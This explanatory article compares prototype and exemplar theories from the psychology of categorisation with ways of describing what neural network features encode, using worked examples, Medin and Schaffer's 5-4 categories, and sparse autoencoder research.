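# Prototypes and exemplars in describing what a neural network feature encodes

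## What a feature is and what it means to describe one

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Programmers set up a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until the outputs are good enough. Because they do not write the network's rules themselves, anyone who wants to know what it has learned must study it after training. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to do this by examining the computations inside the network. Much of the work consists of taking one small part of a network, recording which inputs make it active, and writing down what it seems to encode, such as the colour red or text in French.

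Researchers disagree on what a description of a feature should contain. Some give the one input that activates the feature most strongly, while others give a range of real inputs that activate it. Still others propose sorting those inputs into a few separate groups, or describing what the feature does for the rest of the network. The first two approaches have older counterparts in psychology. Prototype theories explain a human category by a summary or average of its members, and exemplar theories explain it by the members a person remembers.

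### Neurons, directions and activations

A neuron is a small calculation. It takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight that training has set, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. In the original transformer, the design behind today's language models, that function was ReLU, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note in their survey of the field. ReLU replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive sum alone:

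activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + bias)

A neuron's activation for a given input is a single number. People call the activation strong when this number is large, and often say that the neuron fires when it is above zero. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that many newer language models use gated neurons, which multiply two quantities that can each be positive or negative. Some of the four possible sign combinations have quite different functions, so a description that covers only positive activations is incomplete.

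A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 activations for each input, and these can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space gives each neuron a fixed weight, for instance 0.6 for one neuron, 0.8 for another and 0 for the rest. The weighted sum of an input's activations measures how far the input's point lies along the direction. A single neuron is the special case in which that neuron has a weight of 1 and all the others have a weight of 0.

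Neurons may be more than a special case. ReLU acts on each neuron's number separately, so the neurons' own axes affect the computation. Barez and colleagues contrast this with the residual stream, the running total that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. No operation there singles out the axes, so a meaningful direction could point anywhere.

A "unit" is anything in a network whose response to an input is a single number, including neurons and directions. Calling something a unit doesn't imply that the number has a meaning.

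### When a unit counts as a feature

A feature is a unit taken as standing for something, but the field has not settled on a more precise definition. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) acknowledged this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* before defining a feature as a property of the input that most people would recognise. On that definition, the feature is in the text or picture, and the network represents it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, placed features inside the network, as a basic set of directions from which more complex directions can be made. For Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a feature is any subspace of a layer's activity, and further evidence is needed to establish whether it means anything. Barez and colleagues are stricter, requiring a feature both to predict the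 presence of a concept and to causally affect how the network behaves with respect to it.

Suppose some direction gives a high value on every French sentence, but deleting it changes nothing in the network's output. It is a feature in the sense of Joshi and colleagues but fails the test that Barez and colleagues set. Barez and colleagues also allow for concepts that have no natural human description, so a unit could track something real and reusable that no short phrase describes.

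It would be convenient if each neuron in a network fired for one thing, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve, to borrow examples from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), *Toy Models of Superposition*. Some neurons do look like that. Gurnee and colleagues show one that fires on French text. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Gurnee and colleagues also show a neuron that fires on six unrelated sequences of words, and Bricken and colleagues describe one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions.

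If that hypothesis is right, the better units lie along directions that somebody has to find. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features out of many. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the approximation is

x ≈ c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

where x is the list of activations in the layer, c is a constant list, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f(x) says how strongly that feature is active. The SAE computes every f(x) much as a neuron computes its activation, with a weighted sum followed by ReLU. Its training penalises two things: the error in the approximation, and the total of the f values. The second penalty pushes most of them to zero for any given input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons. They examined one with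 4,096 features closely, and their largest had 131,072.

An SAE feature also gives one number per input, so it is a unit too, and it is still hard to describe. According to Tang, Saini and Yao (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, SAEs and related methods consistently produce polysemantic features in practice. It is also unclear whether SAE features improve on neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of SAEs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, add that the label "polysemantic" can depend on what counts as a single concept. For example, a unit that detects dogs and wolves could be described as detecting one concept or two.

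### A worked example

A made-up unit shows how much can turn on the choice of description. Let *a* measure how much one patch of a picture looks like a cat's face, and let *b* measure how much the same patch looks like the front of a car, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Because both numbers concern the same patch, a photograph of a cat sitting on a car does not make both of them high. The unit computes

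activation = max(0, a + b − 0.5)

| Input | a | b | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat face | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Clear car front | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cat face, partly hidden | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cat face, mostly hidden | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat-car mixture | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

If *a* and *b* are the two axes of a square, the unit measures position along one diagonal direction, because its activation depends only on their sum. All the points that activate it form a single connected region on one side of the line a + b = 0.5. Along the straight line from the cat corner to the car corner, *a* falls exactly as fast as *b* rises, so the activation stays at 0.5.

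No such walk exists among photographs, because halfway along it, where *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the picture would have to show something half cat and half car. The space of images has a dimension for every pixel value, and photographs of cats and photographs of cars occupy different parts of it. In computing *a* and *b*, the earlier layers give these two distant groups of pictures the same value along one direction. So a unit with one direction in its own layer can respond to several separate regions in the space of images, at least among images a camera might produce. Artificial blends of pixels could well connect those regions.

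Suppose two researchers study this unit without knowing its formula. One uses activation maximization, which builds an input step by step so that the chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. Every increase in *a* or *b* raises the activation, so the procedure increases both and ends with a cat-car mixture that no photograph shows, at an activation near 1.5. The other searches a large collection of photographs for the top examples, meaning the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, and finds cats and cars at about 0.5. Neither has made a mistake, but the search can miss one of the things that activate the unit. If the clearest car in the collection scored 0.95 on *b* instead of 1, cars would reach only 0.45, and with enough clear cats the nine best photographs would contain no car.

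### Three questions about the same unit

What makes the unit fire? The formula settles this completely: enough cat face, enough car front, or enough of the two added together.

It does not settle what the rest of the network does with the unit. Later layers receive a single number from it, which is 0.5 for a clear cat and 0.5 for a clear car. Neurons in language models have the same limitation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe such a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, and the vector is the same whatever set the neuron off. Later layers may therefore use only what cats and cars share, perhaps a symmetrical front with two round shapes where the eyes or headlights are. (The example has a real model, a neuron in the image network InceptionV1, which Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire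 now traces to a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).)

But later layers may also combine the unit with others. Let *u* be its activation and let *f* measure fur, with a value of 0.6 for a cat or a fur rug and 0 for a car. A later unit that computes max(0, u + f − 0.7) gives 0.4 for the cat. It gives 0 for the car because *f* is 0, and 0 for the rug because *u* is 0. This later unit detects cats, using the cat-and-car unit as part of the evidence. The cat-and-car unit fires under the same conditions whether later layers use it to detect symmetrical fronts or cats, so no number of its activating inputs could show which way it is used.

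*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives a real example of the same gap. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, contributes the name John to the output both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. But the inputs that activate the neuron look like a jumble, and an automated description of them never mentions John.

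Bricken and colleagues want a good set of features to come with a description of when each feature fires that makes sense across varied data, and an account of its downstream effects that is consistent with that description. The description and the account require different evidence. When a description correctly predicts which new texts will activate a feature, Joshi and colleagues classify the result as an association, which does not confirm the feature's causal role. To learn about that role, a researcher has to intervene, for example by setting the activation to zero and seeing how the output changes. Even then, the finding holds only for the conditions tested.

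The description that best informs a reader can differ from a true account of when the unit fires or how it is used. For a real neuron with thousands of incoming weights, the exact formula is true, but a human reader would learn almost nothing from it. A picture of the cat-car mixture shows that the two kinds of evidence add up, but someone who saw only that picture might expect the unit not to respond to an ordinary cat. The photographs correct this error but don't show the addition. A phrase such as "symmetrical front" might capture how later layers use the unit and still mislead, since it could lead the reader to expect a response to owls and buses, for which *a* and *b* may both be zero. Only experiments on people can establish how well each kind of description works for them.

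In the prototype view, a feature encodes what appears in the input that activates it most strongly, which for this unit is the mixture. In the exemplar view, a feature encodes the varied real inputs that activate it, which here are cats and cars, including the partly hidden ones.

Both terms mean something different for features than they do in psychology. In psychology, a prototype is a summary or average of a category, but a feature's prototype is an extreme. In the example, the average of a clear cat and a clear car has *a* and *b* at 0.5 each. Its activation is also 0.5, which is no higher than a plain cat's and is a third of the maximum.

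The change in the meaning of "exemplar" is easier to overlook. In psychology, an exemplar is a stored memory. A person who meets an unfamiliar animal compares it with particular animals encountered before. An exemplar of a feature is only an input that activates it. The cat-and-car unit adds two numbers and subtracts 0.5; it doesn't store photographs or compare new ones with them. A photograph taken after training can be one of its exemplars, and the exemplars a researcher finds depend on the collection searched. Evidence that people classify things by recalling past cases is therefore not evidence that a unit in a network does the same.

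## Prototype and exemplar theories of human categories

Psychologists who study how people sort things into categories face much the same problem as someone studying a unit in a network. They can present items and record responses, but they have to infer what produces those responses. For nearly sixty years they have compared the theory that people store an average of each category with the theory that people store its members. By writing both theories as formulas, they found which observations can distinguish them, and that some observations that had looked decisive fit either one.

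### Typical members and unseen averages

An older theory held that every category is defined by features that each member must have and that together suffice for membership. All members should then be equally good examples. But Medin and Schaffer observe in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978) that cows seem better examples of mammals than whales do. People also confirm faster that a typical member belongs to its category than that an atypical one does.

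Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis proposed in 1975 that many everyday categories have a family resemblance structure, in which members share overlapping features but no single feature has to be common to all of them. They asked people to list the attributes of things such as fruits and pieces of furniture, then scored each item by adding up, for each of its attributes, the number of category members that had it. People tended to rate the highest-scoring items as most typical. Suppose a category contains ten birds, of which ten lay eggs, eight fly, five sing and two swim. A robin that lays eggs, flies and sings scores 10 + 8 + 5 = 23, while a penguin that lays eggs and swims scores 10 + 2 = 12.

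Other evidence came from patterns that people had never seen. In the best-known study, from 1968, Michael Posner and Steven Keele used arrangements of dots. An experimenter makes several arrangements, called prototypes, and shifts the dots in each to produce distorted copies. Participants then learn to group the copies that came from the same prototype. Earlier work had shown that people can learn this without seeing the prototypes, according to the study's abstract, as quoted by Psychology Software Tools.

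Participants saw the prototypes only in the final test. According to Medin and Schaffer's summary, Posner and Keele and several later teams found that participants classified the prototypes almost as quickly and accurately as the copies they had trained on, and better than new copies. After several days, participants had also forgotten more about the trained copies than about the prototypes. People seemed to have averaged the copies and kept the average while the details faded.

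In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch (1978) doubted the theory that people represent a category by a prototype, and distinguished it from prototype effects, which are facts about how people respond.

### The two models as formulas

Both models start from a measure of similarity that falls off with distance:

similarity(x, y) = exp(−c × d(x, y))

Here d is the distance between two items and c is the sensitivity, which sets how fast similarity drops as distance grows. Two identical items have a similarity of 1. With c = 1, the similarity is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.007 at a distance of 5.

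The prototype model compares a new item with the average of each category. The exemplar model compares it with every stored member and adds up the results:

prototype model: S(A) = exp(−c × d(x, average of A))

exemplar model: S(A) = exp(−c × d(x, a₁)) + exp(−c × d(x, a₂)) + …

In both, the probability that a person puts the item in category A is S(A) / (S(A) + S(B)).

When items differ in several ways, the distance is a weighted sum of the differences:

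d(x, y) = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + …

The weights add up to 1 and represent attention. Someone who thinks that colour matters and size doesn't will give colour a large weight, which moves differently coloured items further apart and differently sized ones closer together. According to Smith and Minda's *Prototypes in the Mist* (1998), Robert Nosofsky introduced this formulation in 1984 and 1986. It generalised Medin and Schaffer's exemplar model, which they called the context model.

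Medin and Schaffer had written the similarity as a product. Each feature on which two items differ multiplies their similarity by a number between 0 and 1, and a number near 0 means the feature matters a lot. The two versions agree because exp(−p) × exp(−q) = exp(−(p + q)), so multiplying similarities is the same as adding distances. The product makes it easier to see that a single important difference can cancel any number of matches. Medin and Schaffer's example is a mannequin, which resembles a person in many ways, but nobody would call it a person. In one of their experiments, people sorted schematic faces, and the best-fitting number for eye height was 0.00. According to that fit, a remembered face with a different eye height contributed nothing, however well the nose and mouth matched.

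A small example on a number line shows how much the two models can differ. Category A has members at 0 and 10, which average 5, and category B has members at 6 and 8, which average 7. Let c = 1.

In the prototype model, a new item at 5 has a similarity of 1 to A's average and exp(−2) = 0.135 to B's, so the probability of A is 1 / 1.135, or 88%. In the exemplar model, A's two members are both 5 away and contribute 0.0067 each, for a total of 0.013. B's members are 1 and 3 away and contribute 0.368 and 0.050, for a total of 0.418. The probability of A is therefore 0.013 / 0.431, or 3%.

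| Item | Category | Chance of "A", prototype model | Chance of "A", exemplar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 88% | over 99% |
| 5 | new item | 88% | 3% |
| 6 | B | 50% | 2% |
| 8 | B | 12% | 11% |
| 10 | A | 12% | 87% |

At 10, the models disagree in the opposite direction. The item belongs to A, and the exemplar model gives A 87% because the item matches its own stored example. The prototype model gives A only 12% because 10 is closer to the other category's average of 7 than to A's average of 5. More practice would not correct this error unless the averages changed.

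Category A in this example has two clumps with nothing between them. Flannagan, Fried and Holyoak (1986), in *Distributional Expectations and the Induction of Category Structure*, taught people categories like that, along with categories whose members bunched around one centre. People learned the single-centred categories faster. Early in learning, those who had a category with several clumps responded as if it had one, which in the example would mean putting 5 in A. Learners apparently expect one centre at first and need more experience to give up that expectation.

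### When the two models are the same model

The disagreement in the table depends on the exponential. Suppose similarity were a dot product instead, meaning that one multiplies two items feature by feature and adds the results. For a category with n members,

x·a₁ + x·a₂ + … + x·aₙ = x·(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) = n × (x·average)

The left side is an exemplar model because it compares x with every member, and the right side is a prototype model because it compares x only with the average. The two comparisons differ only by the factor n, which cancels when the categories are equally large, so no experiment could then distinguish the models. On the number line, A's members sum to 10 and B's to 14, so both models would give A a probability of 10/24, or 42%, for every positive item.

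Rosch and Mervis's family resemblance score is a dot product. Adding up how many members share each of a robin's attributes gives the same total as comparing the robin with each member and counting the shared attributes. The match between these scores and people's ratings therefore can't show whether people remember a summary of the category or the individual birds. A neuron's weighted sum is also a dot product, so if its weights equaled the sum of a hundred training images, "it matches their average" and "it adds up its matches to each image" would describe the same arithmetic.

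Medin and Schaffer showed a related result for items with two-valued features, such as red or blue and large or small. They found that prototype models, models that use an item's average distance from all stored members, and models that count how often each feature occurs all reduce to one equation, in which each feature adds evidence independently. A model that uses every stored member therefore makes the same predictions as a prototype model if it only averages the distances.

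Prototype and exemplar theories make different predictions only if close matches count disproportionately. Suppose each mismatching feature multiplies similarity by s, where s is between 0 and 1. An item that differs from one category member in one feature and from another in three has a total similarity of s + s³, while an item that differs from both in two features has a total of 2s². Both items average two mismatches, but the first total is always larger. With s = 0.3, the totals are 0.327 and 0.18. Experiments can test for this difference by giving some items close neighbours while controlling their distance from the category average.

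Medin and Schaffer describe one such study from 1975, in which Barresi, Robbins and Shain kept dot patterns at the same average distance from the prototype but varied how evenly the distortion was spread across the dots. In one condition every dot moved about equally far, and in the other some dots stayed close while others moved a long way. A pure prototype model predicts no difference between the conditions. People learned the uneven patterns faster and generalised better from them, as the exemplar model predicts if physical distance between dots roughly matches perceived distance.

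### The 5-4 categories

The most widely used test of this kind comes from Medin and Schaffer's second and third experiments. It uses four two-valued features, with five training items in category A and four in category B. In the second experiment, the items were cards showing geometric forms that varied in colour, form, size and number. Thirty-two adults went through the nine cards up to sixteen times, guessing each card's category and then hearing the answer.

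The table lists each item's features as ones and zeros. An item's near neighbours are the other training items that differ from it in one feature. The last column shows the average number of errors people made on the item while learning.

| Item | Features | Near neighbours in its own category | Near neighbours in the other category | Mean errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1110 | 1 | 2 | 4.9 |
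| A2 | 1010 | 2 | 0 | 3.3 |
| A3 | 1011 | 1 | 0 | 3.2 |
| A4 | 1101 | 0 | 1 | 4.8 |
| A5 | 0111 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 |
| B1 | 1100 | 0 | 2 | 5.5 |
| B2 | 0110 | 0 | 2 | 5.2 |
| B3 | 0001 | 1 | 0 | 3.9 |
| B4 | 0000 | 1 | 0 | 3.1 |

The prototype of A is 1111, since 1 is the more common value of every feature in that category, and researchers take 0000 as the prototype of B. A1 shares three features with 1111, and A2 shares two. A1 and A2 differ in only one feature, and A1 has the value typical of A for that feature. A1 is therefore at least as close to the prototype as A2, no matter how much attention a person gives each feature, so the prototype model can't predict that A2 will be the easier item.

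The exemplar model predicts the opposite, because A2 closely resembles two items in its own category and none in the other. With s = 0.15 for every feature, a value near the ones that fitted the data, the model gives an 80% chance of classifying A1 correctly and a 95% chance for A2. People made fewer errors on A2 than on A1 while learning (3.3 compared with 4.9), a statistically reliable difference. The rest of the table follows the same pattern, with the most errors on the two items that closely resemble two items in the other category and none in their own.

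In the test after training, people classified A1 correctly 78% of the time and A2 88%, but the difference in their confidence-weighted ratings was too small to be reliable. The two models predicted the ranking of the test items about equally well, with correlations of 0.81 for the exemplar model and 0.79 for the additive one. The exemplar model had a larger advantage in predicting learning errors, with a correlation of 0.99 against 0.81.

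The third experiment repeated the design with schematic faces, which had produced the best earlier evidence for prototypes. Only 14 of the 32 participants mastered the task. They made reliably fewer errors on A2 than on A1, and all 14 responded faster to A2 in a later speed test. Neither difference was reliable across all 32 participants. Medin and Schaffer had found an effect that prototype models can't produce, though it was clearest in the people who had learned the items best.

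A1 and A2 remain the standard diagnostic items. *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task* (2024) explains the contrast in the same terms and examines a variant with five items in each category.

### How the better model changes with practice

By the 1990s exemplar models dominated the field. Smith and Minda suspected that the choice of experiments had favored these models. Most studies used about four items per category, and the categories overlapped heavily. Researchers also tended to fit their models only to data from the end of training, after people had seen the same few items many times. People in these experiments might memorize each item's label and never form a sense of the category.

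Smith and Minda therefore used larger, more distinct categories and fitted the models at successive stages of learning. Each category had seven six-letter nonsense words. One pair of prototypes was gafuzi and wysero, which differ in every letter. In the harder version, category A contained its prototype, five words that differed from it in one letter (such as gafuri), and one exception that shared five letters with the other prototype (such as wysezo).

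Gafuri and wysezo both belong to category A but share no letter in any position. If a learner adds up evidence letter by letter, whatever makes wysezo look like an A makes gafuri look like a B. A general bias towards A doesn't help, because category B contains a pair with the same problem. To classify every word correctly, a learner has to treat combinations of letters as units or remember particular words.

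Smith and Minda fitted both models to each person separately in blocks of 56 trials and scored the fit by the sum of squared errors, where lower is better. Their prototype model used a simple additive similarity. Over the first 168 trials of the harder version of the first experiment, the prototype model scored 0.49 and the exemplar model 0.54. Because this gap looks small, they simulated 500 learners who followed the prototype model exactly and 500 who followed the exemplar model. For the simulated prototype users, the two models scored 0.49 and 0.56, so the observed gap is about as large as one could expect from such short blocks.

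The second experiment ran for 560 trials and showed the reversal. By the last three blocks of the harder version, the exemplar model scored 0.30 and the prototype model 0.65. Performance on the exceptions explains much of the change. For more than 200 trials, people put the exceptions in the wrong category about as consistently as they put ordinary words in the right one, even though they had been corrected on each exception more than sixteen times. After that, they began to learn the exceptions.

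The basic exemplar model could not reproduce the early stage under any settings. When Smith and Minda set it to match people's poor performance on the exceptions, it underestimated people's performance on the prototypes by an average of 19 percentage points. When they set it to match performance on the prototypes, it overestimated performance on the exceptions by 44 points.

In their third experiment, they again used small categories of four items each. To compare how distinct the categories were, they divided the average similarity within categories by the average similarity between them. The ratio was about 1.8 in the first two experiments and 1.2 in this one. The prototype model no longer had an early advantage, and by the end the exemplar model led by 0.13 to 0.73 in the version that no additive rule could solve. With few items and poorly separated categories, people never went through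 a stage that looked like averaging.

The exemplar model fits better late in learning partly because of how the categories were designed. *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a prototype model can't accommodate the exceptions in categories of this type, even when researchers fit it to the correct answers instead of to people's choices. Once people have learned the exceptions, the prototype model must fit their choices less well than the exemplar model. This doesn't show that people compare each new word with all fourteen stored ones, because they might instead store two prototypes and a short list of exceptions.

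### The dispute over what the data require

Smith and Minda next reanalysed 30 data sets from the 5-4 categories in *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000). They concluded that exemplar models fitted better only because those models reproduce people's advantage on training items. Other models fitted as well once they could also produce that advantage. Exemplar theory's qualitative prediction, an advantage for A2 over A1, did not hold across the data sets as a whole. They also warned that findings from such a small and unusual set of items might not generalise.

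Nosofsky (2000), in *Exemplar representation without generalization?*, objected that many of the 30 data sets came from experiments unsuited to the comparison, because extra instructions or other manipulations meant that people did not really face the 5-4 structure. In 2002 Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied to the learning experiments as well. They argued that Smith and Minda had confused what people store with how people choose. The basic exemplar model assumes that a person whose evidence favours A by 60 to 40 will answer A 60% of the time, but a real person might answer A nearly always. They let the model cover both cases by adding an exponent:

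probability of A = S(A)^γ / (S(A)^γ + S(B)^γ)

With γ = 1 this is the original rule. A larger γ makes choices more consistent.

The number-line example shows the effect of γ when c is lowered to 0.1, so that items blur together as they might for a beginner. With γ = 1, the exemplar model classifies the B member at 6 correctly 60% of the time and the outlying A member at 10 correctly 48% of the time. With γ = 5, the figures are 88% and 40%. The model now does well on a typical item and worse than chance on an exception, although it stores only the four members. Smith and Minda had found that the basic version could not produce this combination.

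Nosofsky and Zaki found that the extended model could account for all the results of Smith and Minda's experiments, and that it outperformed prototype models when the test included new items. After their reply, the early data are no longer proof of a stored average, and the two theories are harder to distinguish. When c is small and γ is large, the exemplar model depends almost entirely on average distance. Medin and Schaffer had shown that on two-valued features an average-distance model belongs to the same additive family as a prototype model, so in that range the exponent lets the exemplar model behave like a prototype model.

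Later work has accepted the shift from prototype-like to exemplar-like responses with practice, but has tried to explain it without two separate systems. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) presents a single model that reproduces the course of Smith and Minda's second experiment. The model misclassifies exceptions early, improves little on them for several blocks, and gets them right later. It was meant to match the shape of the learning curve, not the exact figures. The 2024 paper on ecological priors trained a neural network on category problems written by a language model, then fitted the prototype and exemplar models to the network's choices. As training on a task continued, the exemplar model's fit improved relative to the prototype model's. A comparison network showed no such trend. The shift may therefore depend on the kinds of category a learner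 has met before.

Prototype-like behaviour can also appear when a task rewards memory for individual cases. In an experiment in *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, people learned to link category members with particular scenes and had to tell similar scenes apart, such as one forest from another. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the prototype model gave the best fit for most participants, who also classified unseen prototypes better than the items they had studied.

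### Clusters between one average and every member

A person could also divide a category into a few groups and store an average for each, which falls between storing a single average and storing every member. The best-known model of this sort is SUSTAIN, which Bradley Love, Douglas Medin and Todd Gureckis set out in 2004. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025) places SUSTAIN between the older prototype and exemplar theories because it usually represents a category by a few clusters.

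SUSTAIN begins with a single cluster. If a new item fits an existing cluster and that cluster predicts the right category, the cluster's average shifts slightly towards the item. If the prediction is wrong, the model starts a new cluster at that item. A simple category can therefore end up with one cluster, which serves as its prototype, and a category full of exceptions can end up with nearly as many clusters as members. The model also adjusts how much attention each feature receives.

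In the number-line example, category A could reasonably have cluster centres at 0 and 10, and category B one centre at 7. Adding up exponential similarities to the centres, a simplification of SUSTAIN's own rule, gives A a probability of 9% at 5 and 95% at 10. With only these three stored points, both items are classified as they were in the exemplar model. The prototype model failed there because it averaged two distant members into one point, and a person can avoid that without remembering every member.

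Clusters are also consistent with Smith and Minda's experiments, where learners could keep one cluster for the ordinary words and add a new one for an exception. But people can learn categories that a few clusters seem to describe poorly. In a 1995 study by McKinley and Nosofsky, five participants sorted circles that varied in diameter and in the angle of a line drawn inside. The boundary between the categories was strongly curved, but the participants learned it with enough training, and an exemplar model fitted their choices better than the alternatives.

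### Looking for the two representations in the brain

When two models fit people's choices equally well, researchers can also compare them using brain imaging. They fit each model to a person's responses and use it to calculate a number for every trial, such as the test item's similarity to what the model has stored. A brain region tracks the model if its activity rises and falls with that number.

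Michael Mack and colleagues applied this method in 2013 to people who had learned the 5-4 categories. *Occipitotemporal Representations Reflect Individual Differences in Conceptual Knowledge*, which reuses scanning data from this line of work, reports that participants learned the nine training items by trial and error before scanning, then classified those nine and the seven remaining combinations of features in the scanner. The exemplar and prototype models matched people's choices about equally well. Activity in parts of the lateral occipital, prefrontal and parietal cortex tracked the exemplar model, and no region's activity tracked the prototype model. Mack and colleagues concluded that people classify by remembering individual items.

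Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020), in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, note that an earlier study using a different task had found the reverse of Mack's result: the prototype model fit both behaviour and brain data better. They designed a new task to encourage both kinds of memory. Twenty-nine people studied cartoon animals of two invented species, Febbles and Badoons, which varied in eight two-valued features. Every study animal differed from its species' prototype in only two features, so the average was useful for learning the species. Participants saw each animal with its species name instead of guessing the species first, which tends to help memory for individual animals. Each of the four study rounds ended with a test, and a longer test followed the last round.

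In the tests between rounds, accuracy fell steadily as animals differed more from the prototype, as a prototype model predicts. People also classified studied animals correctly 83% of the time, compared with 77% for new animals equally far from the prototype, a difference that only memory of individual animals would explain. By the final test, the advantage for studied animals was no longer reliable.

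The model fits changed in a similar way. Over the first two rounds, Bowman and colleagues could not tell which model fit better for 66% of participants. The prototype model fit better for 56% of participants in the last two rounds and for 66% in the final test. During learning, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus tracked the prototype model, while activity in the inferior frontal gyrus and lateral parietal cortex tracked the exemplar model. In the final test, the researchers found only the prototype signals.

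So practice moved these participants towards the prototype model, whereas it had moved Smith and Minda's away from it. The difference is probably due in large part to the materials. Smith and Minda's harder categories contained exceptions, and people classified the same fourteen words over hundreds of trials with correction. Bowman and colleagues' categories had no exceptions, so learners could forget individual examples with little loss of accuracy.

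The brain locations of the two representations are less settled than the general finding. Blank and Bayer (2022), in *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations*, scanned people doing a dot-pattern task with a single category. They too found signs of both representations in visual areas on both sides of the brain. A finer analysis linked the hippocampus to exemplars, whereas Bowman and colleagues had linked its front part to prototypes. All these studies correlate brain activity with values computed from a model, and the two models' values tend to rise and fall together because an animal close to the members of a species is usually also close to their average.

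### Natural images

Almost all this evidence comes from a few artificial items whose features the experimenter chose. Both models need a list of features to compute a distance, and real objects don't come with one. Murphy and Medin also argued in 1985 that similarity alone can't explain what holds a category together. In *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (2019), Battleday and colleagues took the features from neural networks and other machine-learning methods. They collected more than 500,000 human judgments on 10,000 photographs from ten categories. They then represented each photograph as a point in a network's activation space and fitted prototype and exemplar models there.

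The results depended heavily on the space used to represent the items. With a rich enough representation learned from data, simple prototype models predicted people's choices better than exemplar models did. Exemplar models had done better in the laboratory studies, which used far fewer items.

A category that forms a scattered, irregular shape in one space can form a single compact cloud in another, where its centre summarises it well. Training a network to name objects can encourage such clouds, because the last layer usually has to separate the categories with weighted sums. The network may therefore have already grouped varied cats together before a psychologist computes the average cat, so a good fit from that average does not show that people average photographs. How well an average describes a set of inputs depends on the layer where it is computed.

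### Prototype effects without a stored prototype

The exemplar model has a simple explanation for the results that first persuaded people that the mind stores averages. An average item usually resembles many members of its category and few members of any other. Medin and Schaffer's participants never saw 1111, the average item of category A, during training on the 5-4 categories. In the test they put it in category A 94% of the time, more often than any of the five A items they had studied. When asked to point out new cards, none of the 32 participants identified it as new. The exemplar model, using only the nine training items, predicted that they would put this card in category A 93% of the time.

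Exemplar theory can also explain why people seem to remember a category's average longer than the items they studied, without assuming that the average is stored separately. Medin and Schaffer treat forgetting as stored items becoming less distinct from one another. In an example with three items per category, they raise the similarity of mismatching features from 0.10 to 0.40. Predicted accuracy on one of the studied items falls from about 90% to under two-thirds, while predicted accuracy on a new item starts at about the same level and falls only to 69%. The studied item's accuracy falls further because it loses the benefit of matching a clear memory of itself, which the new item never had.

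*Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* uses an item's total similarity to stored category members to account for both recognition and typicality ratings. Medin and Schaffer's fourth experiment gives some support for the link with recognition. People correctly called a new card new 38% of the time when it had two near neighbours among the training items, 28% when it had three, and 24% when it had four.

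The total can even be highest for an item that is not in memory. Suppose a person stores only the five A items of the 5-4 design, and each mismatching feature multiplies similarity by s. The unseen item 1111 differs from four of them in one feature and from A2 in two, so its total is 4s + s². The stored item A1 matches itself, differs from A2 in one feature and differs from the other three in two, so its total is 1 + s + 3s². When s is 0.15, the total is 1.22 for A1 and 0.62 for 1111. When s is 0.6, it is 2.68 for A1 and 2.76 for 1111, which is the highest total of all sixteen possible items.

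This memory responds most strongly to 1111, although it holds no copy of 1111. The peak moved there because s changed, while the stored items stayed the same. An investigator who could only present items and measure the total could easily conclude, wrongly, that 1111 was stored. The cat-and-car unit also peaks at a mixture that no photograph shows, because of the way it combines evidence.

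## The view that a feature is a template with one best input

The input that activates a unit most strongly may be the best short description of that unit, even if the network doesn't store that input anywhere. For the simplest units, this description is almost complete. The case for the prototype view starts with those units and extends the idea to deeper ones.

### Why a weighted sum has a best input

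For a unit in the first layer of an image network, the weighted sum runs over pixel values. Geometry gives another way to write it:

w·x = ‖w‖ × ‖x‖ × cos θ

Here w is the list of weights and x is the list of pixel values. ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are their lengths (the square root of the sum of the squares), and θ is the angle between them. Doubling every pixel value doubles the sum, so no input is best until something limits the length of x. With that length fixed, the sum depends only on the angle. It is largest when the angle is zero, which makes the input a scaled copy of the weights.

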